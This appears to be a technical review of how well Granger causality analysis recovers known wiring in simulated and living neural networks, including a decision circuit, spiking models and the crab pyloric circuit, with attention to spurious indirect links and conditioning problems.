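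The covariance rule can delete real connections in other networks. Suppose unit 1 feeds unit 2 with weight 0.5, both receive the same fresh input of variance 1 at every step, and each has its own noise of variance 0.25. Their covariance is 1 at the same step and 0.625 when unit 2 is measured one step later, so the rule removes the connection. The conditional Granger value is 0.10, which a standard test would easily detect in 1,000 steps.

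### Adding noise to a trained network

To test Granger analysis on a noiseless network, one can add an independent random number to every unit at every step. In a linear network with no other input, this restores the recovery guarantee. The amount of noise does not matter, because doubling it in all units doubles both the unpredictable part of the source and the error in the target, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

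Each unit must receive its own independent noise. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes networks that receive noise only along the few directions built into W, which keeps the activity in those directions. This makes the network easier to model, but the other directions still have no activity.

When the noise in a tanh network is weak, the activity reveals the Jacobian rather than W. In the settled two-unit network, for example, the Granger value stays low, at about 0.007, whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.001. Stronger noise would move the units off the flat part of the tanh curve and make the weights easier to detect, but it could also flip the stored choice.

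When the noise is weak, the nonlinearity of the network's ordinary activity may cause errors in a linear fit that are much larger than the noise's effect. The experimenter can remove that activity by running the network many times with the same starting state and inputs but different noise, then subtracting the mean across runs at each time step. The remaining deviations closely follow the linear dynamics given by the network's Jacobian. With 100 units and one lag, each unit's regression has 100 coefficients, so ten runs per coefficient requires 1,000 runs.

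Adding noise doesn't change the weights, so scoring the map against W is fair. But the Granger values describe the activity of the noisy network, and if the noise disrupts the task, we can learn little from them about how the original network solves it.

Networks that hold a continuous value are especially vulnerable to noise. In the trained compass networks, a small deviation along the ring neither grew nor decayed much, with a multiplier between 0.991 and 1.044 in every network. If the multiplier is exactly 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step accumulates to a typical drift of 0.32 after 1,000 steps. The network then loses its heading, and the recording is no longer stationary.

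A sensible precaution is to raise the noise gradually and stop before task performance drops or the network starts jumping between stable states. Training with noise from the start, as Krause and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the noise is then part of the network. But it may also produce different weights, so it isn't a way to study a network already trained without noise.

### Checking the condition number

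Before computing any Granger values, the analyst should rescale the traces to variance 1 and check the condition number of the predictors' covariance matrix. Without rescaling, a unit with small values can make the condition number large by itself. For two units with positive correlation r, the condition number is (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 19 for r = 0.9, 199 for r = 0.99 and 1,999 for r = 0.999.

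There is no general condition number above which a map becomes useless. A long recording can compensate for a high condition number if the model is right, but the earlier example with A and B shows that no amount of data helps if the model is wrong. Ulusarslan and colleagues warn that a system can be identifiable in theory but too close to unidentifiable for a numerical method to recover. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) found practical problems even when the starting state was close to, but not in, a subspace that activity cannot leave once inside.

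Rounding sets an upper limit on the usable condition number. Traces in the common 32-bit format have about seven significant digits, and variance scales with the square of amplitude, so at a condition number near 10¹⁴ the weakest direction contains little except rounding error.

The check must include every lag in the model. If a unit keeps 0.99 of its value at each step, its successive values have a correlation of 0.99, so adding just a second lag raises the condition number to at least 199. Unnecessary lags therefore make the conditioning much worse in slowly changing networks.

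A high condition number shows that some units are nearly redundant but not which ones. To find them, the analyst can regress each unit's present value on all the other predictors. The remaining variance, v, is that unit's independent variation. With one lag and T steps, the standard error of any weight from that unit is about √(σ²/(Tv)), where σ² is the target's noise variance. For A and B with an own-noise variance of 0.01, v is 0.02, so 1,000 steps give a standard error of 0.22 for a true weight of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 20,000 steps.

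## The direct test: a multistable decision network

Only one published study seems to have run a standard multivariate Granger analysis on all the units of a multistable network and compared the result with the known wiring. Asadpour and Wong-Lin applied the MVGC toolbox to a simulated six-unit decision circuit. They recovered most of its connections, as they report, but about half of the links they inferred were spurious.

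### The circuit and its eleven connections

*A neural circuit model of decision uncertainty and change-of-mind* (Atiya, Rañó and colleagues, 2019) introduced the circuit to explain how people become unsure of a decision and sometimes reverse it. Each unit stands for a population of neurons. Two sensorimotor units, left and right, receive evidence for the two options and compete. The first to reach a firing rate of 35.5 Hz determines the choice, and two motor units turn that choice into a movement. An inhibitory unit adds up the activity of both sensorimotor units and suppresses an uncertainty unit, which excites both sensorimotor units equally.

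The equations contain 11 connections between different units, out of 30 possible ones:

| Unit | Receives connections from |
|---|---|
| Left sensorimotor | Right sensorimotor, uncertainty |
| Right sensorimotor | Left sensorimotor, uncertainty |
| Inhibitory | Left sensorimotor, right sensorimotor |
| Uncertainty | Inhibitory |
| Left motor | Left sensorimotor, right motor |
| Right motor | Right sensorimotor, left motor |

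The sensorimotor pair normally has two stable states, one for each choice. When feedback from the uncertainty unit becomes strong during a trial, a single neutral state replaces both. The two choice states return as the feedback fades, and noise can then tip the network toward the option that was losing.

The circuit also has a switch outside the six units, a strong inhibitory signal that keeps the inhibitory, uncertainty and motor units silent at the start of a trial. It releases the inhibitory unit 400 milliseconds after the stimulus appears and the uncertainty unit after 500. When a sensorimotor unit reaches 35.5 Hz, the signal shuts both off again and releases the motor units.

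Asadpour and Wong-Lin call the network "trained", but no learning algorithm set its weights. Atiya and colleagues took some parameters from an earlier decision model and chose others so that the simulations resembled published behaviour and brain recordings. Later versions were built in much the same way. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* lists six parameters tuned to behavioural data, and *Explaining distortions in metacognition with an attractor network model of decision uncertainty* describes three as "manually tuned". Scoring is easy in a network built this way because the absent connections are exactly absent, but the study can't show how well the method works with the dense weights that training usually produces.

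### How the analysis was set up

Asadpour and Wong-Lin simulated 2,000 trials at each level of evidence, from 0% (equal inputs) to 100%. They ran another 10,000 trials at low levels to check the results. They counted a rightward choice as correct and a leftward one as an error, since the right input was generally stronger.

They analysed correct and error trials separately, aligning each group once to the start of the stimulus and once to the decision. They smoothed every trace with a 50-millisecond moving average in 5-millisecond steps, then cut the traces into overlapping windows of eight different lengths, from 75 to 400 milliseconds, and left out inactive units. They chose the number of lags by AIC and kept the links that were significant in an F test at the 5% level, corrected for the false discovery rate.

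Windows shorter than 75 milliseconds failed because they did not give a positive-definite matrix. This is more likely because the traces varied in too few independent directions than because there was too little data. A 50-millisecond window has ten rows per trial, so 1,000 trials supply thousands of rows for at most a few dozen coefficients per unit.

### What the maps contained

The reported links appeared only when the choice was hard (evidence below 4%) and the window was 100 milliseconds long. In the window from 420 to 520 milliseconds after the stimulus, the analysis linked the inhibitory and uncertainty units to each other and to the two sensorimotor units. The Granger causality value between the inhibitory and uncertainty units was about 1.9 on error trials and below 0.5 on correct ones. In a second window, which extended to 14 milliseconds after the decision, the analysis also found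 links to and between the motor units.

Asadpour and Wong-Lin then merged the maps. They don't report precision or recall, but the links they describe can be compared with the 2019 equations. In the comparison below, a link "between" two units counts as two links, one in each direction, which matches the number of values printed on the two decision-aligned maps.

| Map | Links | Real | Spurious | Precision | Recall |
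|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-aligned, both outcomes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 27% |
| Decision-aligned, correct trials | 13 | 7 | 6 | 54% | 64% |
| Decision-aligned, error trials | 12 | 5 | 7 | 42% | 45% |
| All merged | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 73% |

The merged map contains 8 of the 11 real connections, but this is only modestly better than chance because the map links more than half of all possible pairs. If its 16 links were placed at random, they would include 5.9 real connections on average, and 8 or more about 11% of the time.

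The score depends slightly on which links count as real. The paper describes the two links from the inhibitory unit to the sensorimotor units as correct, but in the 2019 equations only the uncertainty unit feeds back to the sensorimotor units. Counting those links as real would raise precision to 63% and recall to 77%.

The three missed connections are the ones from each sensorimotor unit to the inhibitory unit, and the one from the left sensorimotor unit to the right. The eight spurious links all join units that have an indirect path between them:

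| Spurious link | Shortest real path |
|---|---|
| Inhibitory → left and right sensorimotor | Through the uncertainty unit |
| Uncertainty → inhibitory | Through either sensorimotor unit |
| Right sensorimotor → uncertainty | Through the inhibitory unit |
| Uncertainty → left and right motor | Through the sensorimotor unit on the same side |
| Inhibitory → left and right motor | Through the uncertainty unit, then a sensorimotor unit |

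Asadpour and Wong-Lin present this pattern as partly reassuring because such links are consistent with combinations of real connections. But the analysis reported links for 8 of the circuit's 11 pairs of units with only an indirect path, and for 8 of its 11 direct connections. It was therefore just as likely to report a link for an indirect path as for a direct connection, even though conditioning on the other units is meant to tell them apart.

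The analysis correctly reported none of the eight pairs that have no path. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight run from a motor unit to one of the four other units. The motor units are silent until the decision, so their activity could help predict that of the other units only in the last 14 milliseconds of one window.

Chance can't explain the spurious links. With 1,000 trials and five lags, a 100-millisecond window supplies about 15,000 rows. If these were independent, the threshold for a Granger causality value in a single test at the 5% level would be about 0.0007. Smoothing makes neighbouring rows overlap, which raises the threshold, but the smallest value printed on the decision-aligned maps is 0.05. Using more trials did not change the results either, as expected from a systematic error.

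### What merging and hard choices contributed

The merged map has one more real connection (from the uncertainty unit to the right sensorimotor unit) and two more spurious links than the best single map, which came from decision-aligned correct trials.

In Asadpour and Wong-Lin's maps, the stimulus-aligned links seem to have been present in both correct and error trials and to have differed only in strength. If so, the correct trials alone give all 16 links, and the error trials add none. The maps don't support the paper's conclusion that an analyst needs both kinds of trial.

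They also recommend hard choices, because easy ones may not activate enough of the connections. This is right for the circuit, largely because the switch keeps the uncertainty unit silent for the first 500 milliseconds, and on easy trials the network often decides sooner. Easy trials also produce hardly any errors to analyse. The accuracy curve that Atiya and colleagues fitted implies about 715 errors in 2,000 trials at 3.2% evidence, but only about five at 25.6%. A network without such a switch might need hard choices much less.

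The 100-millisecond window stood out because it revealed connections that Asadpour and Wong-Lin already knew were there. Someone analysing a brain recording would get different maps from different windows and would have no wiring diagram to help choose between them.

### A check from left–right symmetry

The circuit is symmetric between left and right, and at 0% evidence the two inputs are equal, so correct and error trials are mirror images of each other. The inhibitory and uncertainty units belong to neither side, so the true Granger value between them must be the same for both outcomes.

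The reported values were about 1.9 on error trials and below 0.5 on correct ones, so leaving out the source multiplies the prediction error variance by nearly seven on error trials and by less than 1.7 on correct ones. Asadpour and Wong-Lin say they expected this difference because uncertain decisions are more prone to error, but that can't be the reason at 0%, where an "error" is just a leftward choice. At 3.2% the inputs differ by less than 7%, which seems too little to produce such a gap. The paper doesn't report separate values for the two levels, so it is unclear where the difference comes from.

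The decision-aligned maps are asymmetric too. On correct trials, they show a link from the winning right sensorimotor unit to the losing left one. The mirror-image link on error trials, from left to right, is one of the three missed connections. The maps also show a link from the right sensorimotor unit to the uncertainty unit for both outcomes, but none from the left unit for either.

One result does pass the check. In the stimulus-aligned maps, the links into the losing sensorimotor unit were the stronger ones for both outcomes. Still, the failures suggest that some of the differences between correct and error trials come from the estimation rather than the circuit.

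### Why conditioning left the indirect links in place

A conditional analysis of a linear, fully recorded network would have removed all eight spurious links. Asadpour and Wong-Lin suggest that the standard conditional measure may be at fault and that partial Granger causality might do better. The published equations point to other causes, but this is an inference, since nobody seems to have rerun the simulation to separate the possible causes.

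The omission of inactive units is the easiest explanation to rule out. Leaving out a unit could produce a spurious link if that unit was the relay on an indirect path. But every relay has links of its own in the same maps as the spurious links, so it must have been in the model.

Smoothing probably did not create most of the false connections in the decision circuit by itself, although it seems a more likely cause because each smoothed value covers half of a 100-millisecond window. If every trace in the three-unit chain is averaged over ten steps, a one-lag analysis gives values below 0.001 in all four wrong directions. The values for the two real links fall from 0.49 to 0.11 and 0.14, so smoothing may have hidden real connections in the decision circuit.

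A more likely cause is that the traces leave out part of the circuit's memory. Each sensorimotor unit has a slow synaptic variable, which stores its past activity for about 100 milliseconds, and a firing rate that depends on this variable and on noise. The analysis apparently used the firing rates, since the decision threshold is in hertz. If so, the traces omit the synaptic variables, much as an LSTM's outputs omit its cell state.

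The inhibitory unit can partly replace this missing memory because it accumulates the activity of both sensorimotor units. Suppose a unit's trace is a stored value plus independent noise at each time step, both with variance 1. A second unit, which has no noise, averages the first unit's previous nine values. With one lag, the first unit's own past provides one noisy reading of the stored value, which gives an error variance of 1.5. Adding the second unit brings the number of readings to ten and lowers the error variance to 1.09. The Granger value from the second unit to the first is therefore 0.32, and it is still 0.04 with ten lags, although the second unit has no influence on the first.

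This could explain the links from the inhibitory unit to the sensorimotor units and some of the links to the motor units, which receive the sensorimotor firing rates directly. In both cases, the inhibitory unit's past would contain information about the sensorimotor units that is missing from their own smoothed traces.

The switch is another likely cause, because it drives four of the six units and is missing from the table. If the simulations kept the 2019 timings, the uncertainty unit was silent for the first 80 milliseconds of the 420–520 millisecond window, so the connection from the inhibitory unit could affect it only during the last 20. The inhibitory unit had been active since 400 milliseconds, so its level partly reflected how much time had passed. A linear model could predict from that level when the uncertainty unit would start to rise, even if the two were not connected. Subtracting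 the average trace would remove much of this effect, because the switch opens at the same moment in every trial, but the paper does not mention doing so.

At the decision, the switch turns off the inhibitory and uncertainty units and frees both motor units at the same moment. All four spurious links to the motor units come from the window that contains this moment. Adding the switch to the model as a known input would only partly help, because it pushes units below a threshold, and a linear term can't fully describe that effect.

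The lack of noise in some units probably makes all of these errors larger. The 2019 equations have no noise term for the inhibitory, uncertainty or motor units, and *Explaining distortions in metacognition with an attractor network model of decision uncertainty* adds noise only to the sensorimotor units. The full model's prediction error for the other four units can therefore be very small, so even a trivial improvement gives a large ratio. Six of the eight spurious links end at one of these four units, but so do 13 of the 19 absent connections, so the count is not evidence for this explanation.

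Sorting the trials may also have contributed. The stimulus-aligned analysis sorted trials by the eventual choice and, for some units, kept only those with decision times above 500 milliseconds. Both criteria depend on activity during or after the window. Aligning trials to the decision is also a form of selection, because it fixes the winning unit's firing rate at 35.5 Hz at one moment, and most of the window comes before that moment. Selection could distort links into the sensorimotor units, but it is less likely to explain values near 1, because selecting trials by a choice that depended on many values produced a false link of only 0.03 in the earlier example.

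### Why three connections were missing

Asadpour and Wong-Lin attribute the missed connections to low neural activity. Low activity hides a connection if it keeps a unit below its threshold, where small changes have no effect. But a low level of fluctuation throughout the network does not by itself hide one, because scaling all the noise equally leaves linear Granger values unchanged. *Granger Causality Maps for Langevin Systems* (2025) proves that this also holds in continuous time. The values depend instead on how strongly the source fluctuates compared with the rest of the network.

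The test probably missed the two connections to the inhibitory unit because that unit has no noise. Its rate of change depends only on its present value and on the summed activity of the two sensorimotor units, so two of its successive values are enough to work out the input it has just received. Its own past can therefore provide most of the information that the sensorimotor traces would add. Low activity is a poor explanation, because between 420 and 520 milliseconds the inhibitory unit is active and, on most trials, the sensorimotor units are climbing toward the decision threshold.

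The connection from the left sensorimotor unit to the right is harder to explain. The left unit loses on correct trials, so its low activity could hide the connection. But it wins on error trials, when the connection should be as visible as the right-to-left connection is on correct trials.

### Follow-up work

No one seems to have replicated the study. Atiya and colleagues published their code, so a replication would take little work. A rerun could save the synaptic variables as well as the firing rates, skip the smoothing, add the switch as an input and give every unit a little independent noise. Making these changes one at a time would show which one removes the indirect links.

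The same research group has since tested dynamic causal modelling. In *Limitations of variational Laplace-based dynamic causal modelling for multistable cortical circuits* (2026), the method picked the correct architecture from a list of candidates for simulated circuits with two stable states, coexisting oscillations or chaos. But its estimates of the connection strengths between circuits were wrong in all three settings, and the reconstructed circuits behaved quite differently from the originals. A Granger analysis also has a harder task, because it has to find the architecture without a list of candidates.

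Asadpour and Wong-Lin leave deep and recurrent networks from machine learning to future research, and there still seems to be no published test on the hidden units of a recurrent network trained by gradient descent. Most research that combines Granger causality with trained networks uses the network to find links in other data, as *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) does. Simeon's tanh networks come closer, but their weights are random and the refinement step is not a Granger test.

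## Tests on other networks with known wiring

The closest precedent for a test on trained hidden units is *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (Seth, 2005), which applied a VAR-based Granger analysis to the activity of model networks optimized to keep a simulated head and eye fixed on a target. In the resulting maps, networks with rich, adaptive behaviour had denser links and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs than networks with simpler behaviour. The maps could also predict how damage to a network would affect its function.

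A map of links can correctly predict the effects of damage even if some of its links are spurious. In the three-unit chain with weights of 0.8, silencing unit 1 lowers the variance of unit 3 by 20%, although the two aren't directly connected. A map with a spurious link from unit 1 to unit 3 would predict this effect. Seth's lesion result therefore suggests that the links reflected real influence, but some of that influence may have been indirect.

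The lesion test would be easy to repeat on a trained recurrent network. An experimenter can silence each hidden unit in turn, measure how much the task error rises, and compare that increase with the strength of the unit's outgoing links.

Most other tests used simulated neurons that communicate by spikes, the brief electrical pulses of real neurons. These networks were not trained for a task, but their wiring is known exactly. The results are much better than those for the decision network.

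### Indirect links in spiking networks

Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008), in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, built a chain of five spiking neurons with equal weights. Each neuron received its own random noise, and the analysis used eight lags of one millisecond. These are the pairwise Granger values:

| From | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
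|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Neuron 2 | | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Neuron 3 | | | 2.02 | 1.25 |
| Neuron 4 | | | | 2.11 |

Only the first value in each row belongs to a real connection. Two of the six false values, 0.94 and 1.25, are higher than the value for the real connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2, so no threshold could separate real from false links. Conditional analysis removed all six false links and kept the four real ones. Values in the backward direction were at most 0.02 even in the pairwise analysis.

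The pairwise values of the real connections also grow along the chain, as in the linear chain. Cadotte and colleagues corrected for this in the same way. Subtracting neuron 1's value for neuron 3 (0.55) from neuron 2's (1.38) leaves about 0.82, and the corrected values for the next two connections are 1.08 and 0.86. The linear theory therefore worked well here even though the neurons spike.

They then placed a similar chain inside a network of 100 neurons and analysed only the five in the chain. Conditional analysis again returned only the chain, even without data from the other 95 neurons. This is weak evidence that the method works on partial recordings, because the test was lenient. The chain's weights were 40 millivolts, while most other excitatory weights were between 1 and 4. Each excitatory neuron also connected to every other neuron, so the five neurons had 20 connections among themselves,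 and the analysis found only the four strongest. In a trained network with dense weights, the same result would count as a recall of 20%.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2014), in *Granger Causality Network Reconstruction of Conductance-Based Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Systems*, tested the conditional method on a complete recording of 100 neurons. An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its input until its voltage reaches a threshold, then emits a spike and resets. The neurons were sparsely and randomly connected, and each received its own stream of randomly timed input pulses. They chose the number of lags by BIC and applied the method to long, steady recordings of the voltages.

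With a standard significance threshold, the map agreed with the wiring for nearly every pair. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the Granger values by size, the values fell into two groups with a gap between them, and any threshold in the gap reproduced the wiring exactly. An analyst could use such a gap to choose a threshold without knowing the wiring. A map made from spike times alone was similarly accurate, and its Granger values also had a gap.

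The gap in Granger values probably depends on all the connections having the same strength. It disappeared when 20 of the 100 neurons were inhibitory and the strengths differed by type, although the map was still very accurate. The weights of a trained recurrent network usually form a continuous range down to zero, so there is no reason to expect a gap there.

This test met most of the premises. Every neuron was in the table and had independent noise, the input rates were constant, and the sampling was faster than the interactions. However, the dynamics were strongly nonlinear, and the table held voltages but not the synaptic conductances, which store recent input for a few milliseconds. Omitting synaptic memory may have been a major source of false links in the decision network, but it did little harm here, perhaps because the memory was short and no other neuron held the same information.

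Granger causality can detect inhibitory connections, although Cadotte and colleagues warned that it cannot. In *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011) used it to recover the wiring of a ring of three neurons that inhibited one another, and found equivalent results when they made the connections excitatory. This fits the linear formula, which squares the weight, so the sign has no effect. Kispersky and colleagues add that inhibition may have no detectable effect on a neuron that is already silent. The same limitation applies to a ReLU hidden unit whose output is already zero, because further inhibition leaves it at zero.

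### Why a linear model can work on spikes

Zhou and colleagues explain their result through the residuals. When a VAR predicts a neuron's voltage from its past, the errors are small except when the neuron fires and its voltage suddenly resets. The residuals are therefore close to a series of sharp pulses at the spike times. If the neuron drives another, the second neuron's residual changes slightly and consistently after each pulse. The Granger value is approximately the sum of the squared correlations between the source's earlier residuals and the target's later ones, so it is close to zero when no such change follows.

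Removing the predictable part first is essential for smooth signals. A common alternative is to average the target's raw voltage around the source's spikes, but in a two-neuron network this suggested influence in both directions when only one existed. Raw correlations have the same problem in the earlier linear network, where unit 2 feeds unit 1 with a Granger value of 0.43. Unit 2 has a correlation of 0.75 with unit 1's next value, but unit 1 also has a high correlation, 0.61, with unit 2's next value, because unit 2 changes slowly. The Granger value from unit 1 to unit 2 is zero.

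If the analyst uses spike times instead of voltages, each trace contains only zeros and ones. A linear model can fit any function of a single such value exactly, because a line passes through any two points. This removes one of the main difficulties with tanh units, the curvature in a single source's effect on a target. Only the joint effect of several spikes may differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the difference is small if each spike has little influence.

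In *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) recovered a whole network from spikes without conditioning. They simulated 100 excitatory neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a detailed model of how a neuron generates a spike. Each neuron had a 25% chance of a connection to any other and received independent random input. They recorded spikes in half-millisecond bins and computed a Granger value for each ordered pair of neurons, using the source's activity three milliseconds earlier.

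The area under the ROC curve was 1, both for the whole network and when the analysis used only 20 of the 100 neurons. Pairwise analysis failed badly on the five-neuron chain, but the connections in that chain were far stronger.

In the Hodgkin–Huxley network, a spike in the source changed the target's chance of firing in a given bin by less than 0.01. Tian and colleagues show that these changes multiply along an indirect path. Suppose every connection raises the chance by 0.005 and all neurons fire at the same rate. The Granger value of a connection is then about 0.005². A typical pair also has about six paths through one intermediate neuron (98 × 0.25²), which together raise the chance by 0.00015. The false Granger value these paths produce is therefore about a thousand times smaller than the real one. With a Bonferroni correction for 9,900 tests, detecting the real connection would take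 about seven minutes of data and detecting the false one about five days.

The linear chain shows the same effect as its weights shrink. These are pairwise values:

| Weight | Real connection, 1→2 | False link, 1→3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.0074 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 100 |

When coupling is weak, false links are easy to tell from real ones by the size of their Granger causality values, but they can still be statistically significant if the recording is long enough. A gap in the values is therefore more useful than a p-value for identifying the real links.

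The result is also weak evidence for Granger causality in particular. Tian and colleagues prove that for spike trains, the Granger value approximately equals both the squared delayed correlation and twice the transfer entropy, and all four measures they tested recovered the wiring equally well. A plain correlation is enough when the traces have almost no memory and the neurons are nearly unrelated. These relations no longer hold for continuous voltages, where delayed correlation could give the wrong wiring. The traces of hidden units are more like these voltages than like spikes.

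### Denser wiring, shared input and synchrony

Accuracy fell in both groups' simulations as the networks moved away from these conditions. Tian and colleagues report the following minimum areas under the ROC curve, first for all the data and then for periods in which the neurons were not firing in synchrony:

| Change to the network | All data | Asynchronous periods |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized activity | 0.88 | 0.99 |
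| Moderately correlated inputs | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Inhibitory neurons added | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Selecting asynchronous periods worked very well here, but a network that stores a choice may have no such periods, because every unit involved reflects the choice at every step while the network holds it. Selecting rows by their activity can also create dependence between units, as sorting trials by outcome does, so this method would need testing on a network where we know which connections are absent.

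Zhou and colleagues varied how much input two neurons shared. At first, the Granger value of the real connection was about ten times that of the false one in the opposite direction, but this ratio fell rapidly as the shared portion grew, and eventually recovery failed. Shared input that reaches both neurons simultaneously does not interfere with recovery in a linear network, but spiking neurons can respond to it at slightly different times, and then the first neuron's firing predicts the other's.

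When the neurons were nearly synchronous, sampling their voltages more often restored the wiring map. Faster sampling helps only if there is a small delay between units to detect. The hidden units of a recurrent network update together at discrete steps, so an analyst who already records every step cannot sample any faster.

Recovery was also less accurate in densely connected networks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a single connection is harder to detect when the neuron receives many others. In an exactly linear network, the full model would subtract the effects of the other inputs, so density alone would not matter. In a spiking network, a linear model subtracts these effects only partly, and what remains acts as extra noise. A dense tanh network should have the same problem unless the analyst uses the tanh of each trace as a predictor.

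### A living circuit with a steady rhythm

The pyloric circuit in a crab's stomach is one of the few living circuits whose connections are fully known. It produces a rhythm with a period of about a second, in which its three main groups of neurons, called PD, LP and PY, fire in that order. Of the six possible connections between the groups, all exist except the one from PY to PD, and all five are inhibitory.

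Kispersky and colleagues recorded the circuit in four animals, smoothed the spikes into firing rates, and applied Granger causality with a 400-millisecond window. In every animal, the map was a loop that followed the firing order, from PD to LP to PY and back to PD. It missed three of the five real connections and included the one possible connection that does not exist. Three links placed at random would include 2.5 real connections on average, so this map, with two, is slightly worse than chance. Partial Granger causality gave the same values.

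They attribute the false link from PY to PD to the circuit's rhythm. PD's own pacemaker makes it fire at a predictable time after PY, so PY's activity helps to predict PD's without causing it. To check this, they simulated three neurons connected in the same pattern but used independent noise to make them fire irregularly. The analysis then found four of the five connections, narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06), and correctly found no link from the third neuron to the first (p = 0.33).

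The short window may have contributed. For example, three unconnected units could be driven by a clock with a ten-step cycle, with PD on for three steps, LP for the next three and PY for the last four. In a model with four lags, PD's past is all zeros at four points in the cycle, but PD switches on at only one of them. PY's past distinguishes that point from the other three, so it helps predict PD even though the two are unconnected. With a full cycle of lags, PD's own past would be enough to predict it, but the other units' pasts would then add nothing, and real connections would disappear along with false ones. Kispersky and colleagues avoided long windows for this reason. The recordings were also short, at 3 to 10 seconds, so each contained only a few cycles.

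Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity*, returned to this circuit with a different model. Their point-process model predicts the chance of a spike at each moment by passing a weighted sum of earlier spikes through an S-shaped curve. They also replaced the Granger score with the size of the fitted influence, measured as the area under the curve that describes how a source's spike affects the target over time.

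Both changes were necessary. Across four recordings, they checked whether the connection that does not exist came out as the weakest of the six:

| Model | By Granger score | By size of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear firing rates | Wiring not recovered | 2 of 4 recordings |
| Point process | 0 of 4 recordings | 4 of 4 recordings |

The paper's title refers to the result in the last cell of this table, where the fitted coefficients succeeded and Granger causality failed. All six influences were statistically significant in the point-process model, including the one from PY to PD. A threshold gives the right wiring only if the analyst already knows roughly how many connections to expect.

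Identifying the absent connection was also easier than it looks. The three influences that run against the firing order always came out as strong inhibition, because the target never fired within the time window after the source. That left three candidates for the absent connection, and guessing among them would pick the right one in all four recordings about 1% of the time. The result is still good evidence, but the four animals share one circuit and one firing order, so they are not independent tests of the method.

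Experiments with drugs provide stronger support. Picrotoxin blocks many of the circuit's inhibitory synapses, and after Gerhard and colleagues applied it, the five estimated influences fell by 85% on average. The influence from PY to PD remained the weakest. An experimenter can similarly halve a known set of weights in a recurrent network and check whether the estimated coefficients fall by the right amount.

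Gerhard and colleagues also simulated their fitted models to check whether they produced realistic activity. The linear model's firing rates diverged within a few seconds, while the point-process model maintained the rhythm for at least 500 seconds in nine of ten runs. Simulation is also a simple way to test a VAR fitted to a multistable network. A stable VAR with Gaussian noise produces activity whose distribution has a single peak at its mean, so it cannot reproduce units that settle at either 1.915 or −1.915. However, a realistic simulation does not prove that the wiring is right, since the point-process model maintained the rhythm with or without its influence from PY to PD.

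A better estimator of predictive influence may also be enough to recover this circuit's wiring. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* reports recovering the correct pattern of connections in a simulation of it. The method estimates transfer entropy from exact spike times, without time bins or a linear model. It does not apply directly to hidden units, which have a value at every step and no spikes.

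Tian and colleagues also analysed spikes from the mouse brain and report areas under the ROC curve above 0.97, but the wiring of those neurons is unknown. They fitted two bell curves to the logarithms of the scores and took one to represent connected pairs and the other unconnected pairs. The high areas show that the two fitted curves barely overlap, but they are not evidence that either group matches the anatomy.

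### Link strength and connection strength

These tests also gave conflicting evidence on whether a higher Granger value means a stronger connection. Cadotte and colleagues varied one weight between two neurons from 0 to 75 millivolts, with 100 simulations at each level. The Granger value barely changed below 15 millivolts, rose almost linearly up to 45, and then levelled off. (They give the weights in their first five-neuron chain as 15 millivolts, but on this curve the first connection's Granger value of 0.92 corresponds to a weight of about 43 millivolts.) Zhou and colleagues found that the Granger value grew with the square of the weight, as the linear formula predicts for weak connections.

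Kispersky and colleagues found little or no relation between a connection's strength and its Granger value. They used 84 versions of a simulated pyloric circuit, made by running 12 networks at seven temperatures. For each of the five connections, strength explained at most 5% of the variation in Granger value across the versions. The circuit has no connection from PY to PD, but the Granger value for that pair was often as high as those for real connections. It averaged 0.22 in networks with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in those with an abnormal one, which supports the view that regular oscillation produces the false link.

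Cadotte and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues changed one weight and kept the neurons the same, whereas the 84 circuits also differed in the electrical properties of their neurons, which can compensate for a weak or strong synapse. This compensation is the robustness that Srinivasan and Stevens say makes Granger analysis fail.

An analyst can reasonably use Granger values to follow one connection in a trained recurrent network while changing only its weight. The values are less reliable for ranking all the connections in a network, because hidden units differ in how much they vary and how saturated they are. The same differences make them less reliable for comparing two networks, or the same network before and after training.

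### How hidden units differ from these neurons

The favourable results come from networks in which each neuron has its own source of randomness and no single spike matters much. Spiking neurons do not guarantee good results. Yoon's ring networks also consisted of spiking neurons, but strong recurrence led a standard model to infer false connections, as Das and Fiete had found in similar circuits. The crab's neurons also communicate partly by spikes, but their regular rhythm left little independent variation.

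Hidden units often have weak individual weights, but a dense network of them does not belong in the favourable group because it has many more indirect paths. In a network of 100 linear units, random weights with mean 0 can have a standard deviation of about 0.1 before the network becomes unstable. At that size, each path through one intermediate unit has a typical strength of only 0.01, but 98 such paths connect every pair. Their random signs partly cancel, and their total strength has a standard deviation of 0.099. Indirect influence after two steps is therefore about as strong as direct influence after one, so the pairwise approach that worked on the Hodgkin–Huxley network would fail. Conditioning on the other units is necessary, and it requires a complete recording and a model of the right form.

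Conditioning is also harder for hidden units. If 100 neurons had pairwise correlations of 0.01, the condition number of their covariance matrix would be about 2, and the analysis could easily separate their effects. If 100 hidden units follow the same stored choice and have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the condition number is 901, and small errors in the model affect the map much more.

Two-valued traces also lose most of their advantage. A unit in a bistable network spends most of its time near two values, so a straight line describes its output well once it has settled. But it keeps the same value for a whole trial, as do many other units, whereas a neuron's spikes occur at times that partly reflect its own noise.

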